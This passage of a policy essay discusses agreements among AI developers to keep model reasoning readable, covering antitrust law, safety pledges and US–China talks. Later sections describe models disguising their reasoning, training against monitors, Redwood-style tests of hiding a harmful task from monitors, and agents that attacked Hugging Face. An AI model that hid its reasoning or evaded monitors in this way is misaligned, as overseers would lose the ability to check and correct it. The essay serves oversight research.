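An agreement to give up a cheap design could break competition law. If hidden reasoning halves the cost of running a model, and the leading developers all promise not to use it, their customers pay more than they otherwise would. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) identifies four dangers under American law: competitors might restrict output, fix prices, divide the market or exchange sensitive commercial information.

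An agreement between competitors can be illegal even if it is well intended. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who said competition forces them to be careless would be making a similar argument.

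Competition authorities also have reason to be suspicious when rivals discuss safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. An agreement between AI developers should therefore set a minimum and leave each company free to do more.

Even a groundless antitrust investigation can discourage companies from cooperating. In 2019, the US Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to cut emissions further than the federal government planned to require. It closed the case a few months later without taking action, but other companies considering a similar deal would have seen the risk. Felstead argues that fear of investigation may prevent useful cooperation on AI safety even if it would be legal. American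 regulators added to the uncertainty in 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Anthropic asked for new guidance the same year.

Some forms of cooperation are legally much safer than others. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which restricted neither company's products. Shared tests and accident reports should also be fairly easy to defend, as long as companies don't use them to exchange business secrets. A joint pause, or a joint refusal to use recurrent depth, is harder to defend because it directly limits what the companies sell.

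Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new legislation based on existing schemes for joint research and information sharing. American law already reduces the potential damages for companies that register a joint research project with the government. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Congress could create a similar arrangement for AI safety, with conditions that stop developers from using it to raise prices.

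Developers could reduce the legal risk by reporting to an independent evaluator instead of to each other. The evaluator could see confidential information but publish only the depth of each company's models, so no company would learn its rivals' plans. A law requiring every developer to keep its models' reasoning readable would avoid most of the legal risk, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

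### What has become of the promises so far

AI companies and governments have made several promises that could restrain the race, but most of them concern speed or safety in general:

| Promise | What it is mainly about | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | Speed | Dropped in February |
| OpenAI's clause on what it may do if rivals are less careful | Safeguards in general | Under review, with OpenAI's other safety rules |
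| Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" | Speed | Companies have started on the first of three steps |
| Access for outside evaluators | Oversight, including monitoring | Running at Anthropic, in a pilot at OpenAI |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies' internal controls | Signed, voluntary |
| US–China dialogue | Shared risks and human control | Under way, no binding rules |

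The change in Anthropic's pledge shows how competition can weaken a promise that a company makes alone. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company without such a lead has the most to lose by pausing, so the pledge no longer applies when the temptation to cut safeguards is greatest. The pledge never required readable reasoning, but under the old version Anthropic might have had to pause if it couldn't monitor its models.

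OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a similar condition. The April 2025 version allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and conclude that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger.

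Such a clause can support an agreement, because a developer that wants its rivals to keep their safeguards has a reason not to provoke them. But it won't deter a developer that doesn't care whether others are careful, and one reckless company could give all the rest an excuse to weaken their safeguards. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face, so the clause may change.

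In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. The first step of his plan was to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Coordination between companies and then between countries would follow, according to the news agency ANI. Slower progress would give people more time to develop ways of checking AI, but a company could slow down and still make each new model harder to interpret.

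Anthropic took a step relevant to checkability when it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI. It announced this in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction is unjustified.

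However, Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture, which is what an evaluator would most need to know to confirm that a company hasn't adopted hidden reasoning. It worries about leaks because evaluators may also work with its competitors, but it says it would generally try to share such details if they were highly relevant to a risk. METR might also learn enough from Anthropic's employees, who can talk to METR's team much as they would to colleagues. Redwood's proposal relies on the same idea.

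Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz also concludes that it falls short, though he praises the choice of organisations (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Transluce's assignment lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

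Even so, some of this work directly addresses whether AI systems can be checked. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators can receive source code and talk to the engineers responsible if their work requires it. OpenAI may therefore be giving fewer people a narrower assignment, but with access to some information that Anthropic usually withholds.

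Both companies choose their own evaluators and could end the arrangements. The White House accord, which six companies signed with President Trump in September, adds only a little pressure to continue them. It commits the signatories to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI cites it as one reason for its pilot. But NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor could also confirm that a company has good internal controls without checking whether anyone can follow its AI's reasoning.

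### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China dialogue is the only item in the table that includes developers in both countries, at least indirectly. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements from September. The governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither promise limits what a company may build.

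Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a useful start, because two countries can't verify a promise about readable reasoning until they agree on how to measure readability.

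At the meeting, Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation but announced no major breakthrough, and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on selling technology to China days before the meeting. The restrictions make an agreement harder to reach, because China may suspect that an American proposal to limit AI designs is another attempt to hold it back.

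Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is vague. It could describe an officer who studies a plan for an hour, or one who watches a machine carry out a hundred attacks and can press a stop button.

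### Reasoning that only looks readable

A rule requiring readable reasoning could lead developers to train models whose reasoning reads well but reveals little. Suppose an agreement requires an average readability score of 3.5 out of 4. A developer whose model scores 3.1 could train it against the grader until it scores 3.6. The sentences would be clearer, but the model might also have learned to leave out anything that sounded suspicious. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, a lead author on the 2025 warning, describes OpenAI research showing that using a reasoning monitor as a training reward makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

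A readability score should therefore never be a training target, and an agreement shouldn't rely on it alone. Davies and Bearman recommend several tests of whether the reasoning is genuine. With the retailer's planning system, they might work like this:

| What the tester does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Mentions that the chief executive likes a certain supplier | The system picks that supplier but its reasoning never mentions the remark |
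| Changes a shipping cost in the reasoning from $4 to $40 | The plan stays the same |
| Rewrites the reasoning in different words with the same meaning | The plan gets much worse |

The first result suggests that the system invented a justification for a choice it had made for another reason. The second suggests that it worked out the plan outside the text. The third suggests that the exact wording carried information that a reader couldn't see.

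A developer might learn to pass these tests too. Redwood Research proposes harder ones, in which researchers ask a model to secretly do a harmful task while doing an ordinary one. They then train it to hide the harmful task from monitors and measure how often it succeeds. An easily monitored model would have trouble doing the harmful task without writing something that gives it away. Researchers could also examine real cases of misbehaviour and look for the largest reasoning step the model never wrote down.

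Limiting opaque serial depth offers some protection whatever the text looks like, because the model has to write something down to complete a long plan. That text could still be garbled or misleading, so the limit works best alongside tests of the text. A company that cheats on one measure may also reveal it through another, for instance by reporting that its model's reasoning is very readable but that its monitors miss half of all misbehaviour.

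The objection is likely to become stronger as models improve. Davies and Bearman note that, by OpenAI's measurements, Astra is substantially better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic found a slight increase in this ability in one of its recent models, while Google DeepMind found none in Gemini 4 Argon. A model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so, but the ability makes a clean result less reassuring. An agreement would need to let evaluators change their tests as models change, without renegotiation each time.

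Genuine reasoning is also useless as a check if nobody reads it. OpenAI says its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the monitoring wasn't running at the time. Developers would therefore have to promise both to keep the reasoning readable and to run their monitors, and evaluators would have to check how much of the models' work the monitors cover.

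None of these agreements would make the retailer's head of logistics read a plan. To encourage that, retailers could all hire the same auditor to slip faulty plans into their approval queues every quarter and publish the share that each company's staff caught. With the figures from the prisoner's dilemma and a δ of 0.9 per quarter, discovering cheating within nine quarters is enough to deter it, and the auditor would usually discover it within one. But retailers that promised each other to review every plan might have to convince a competition authority that they weren't agreeing to be slow. A certificate that any retailer could earn or give up would be legally safer, but a retailer would keep it only as long as enough customers cared about it.
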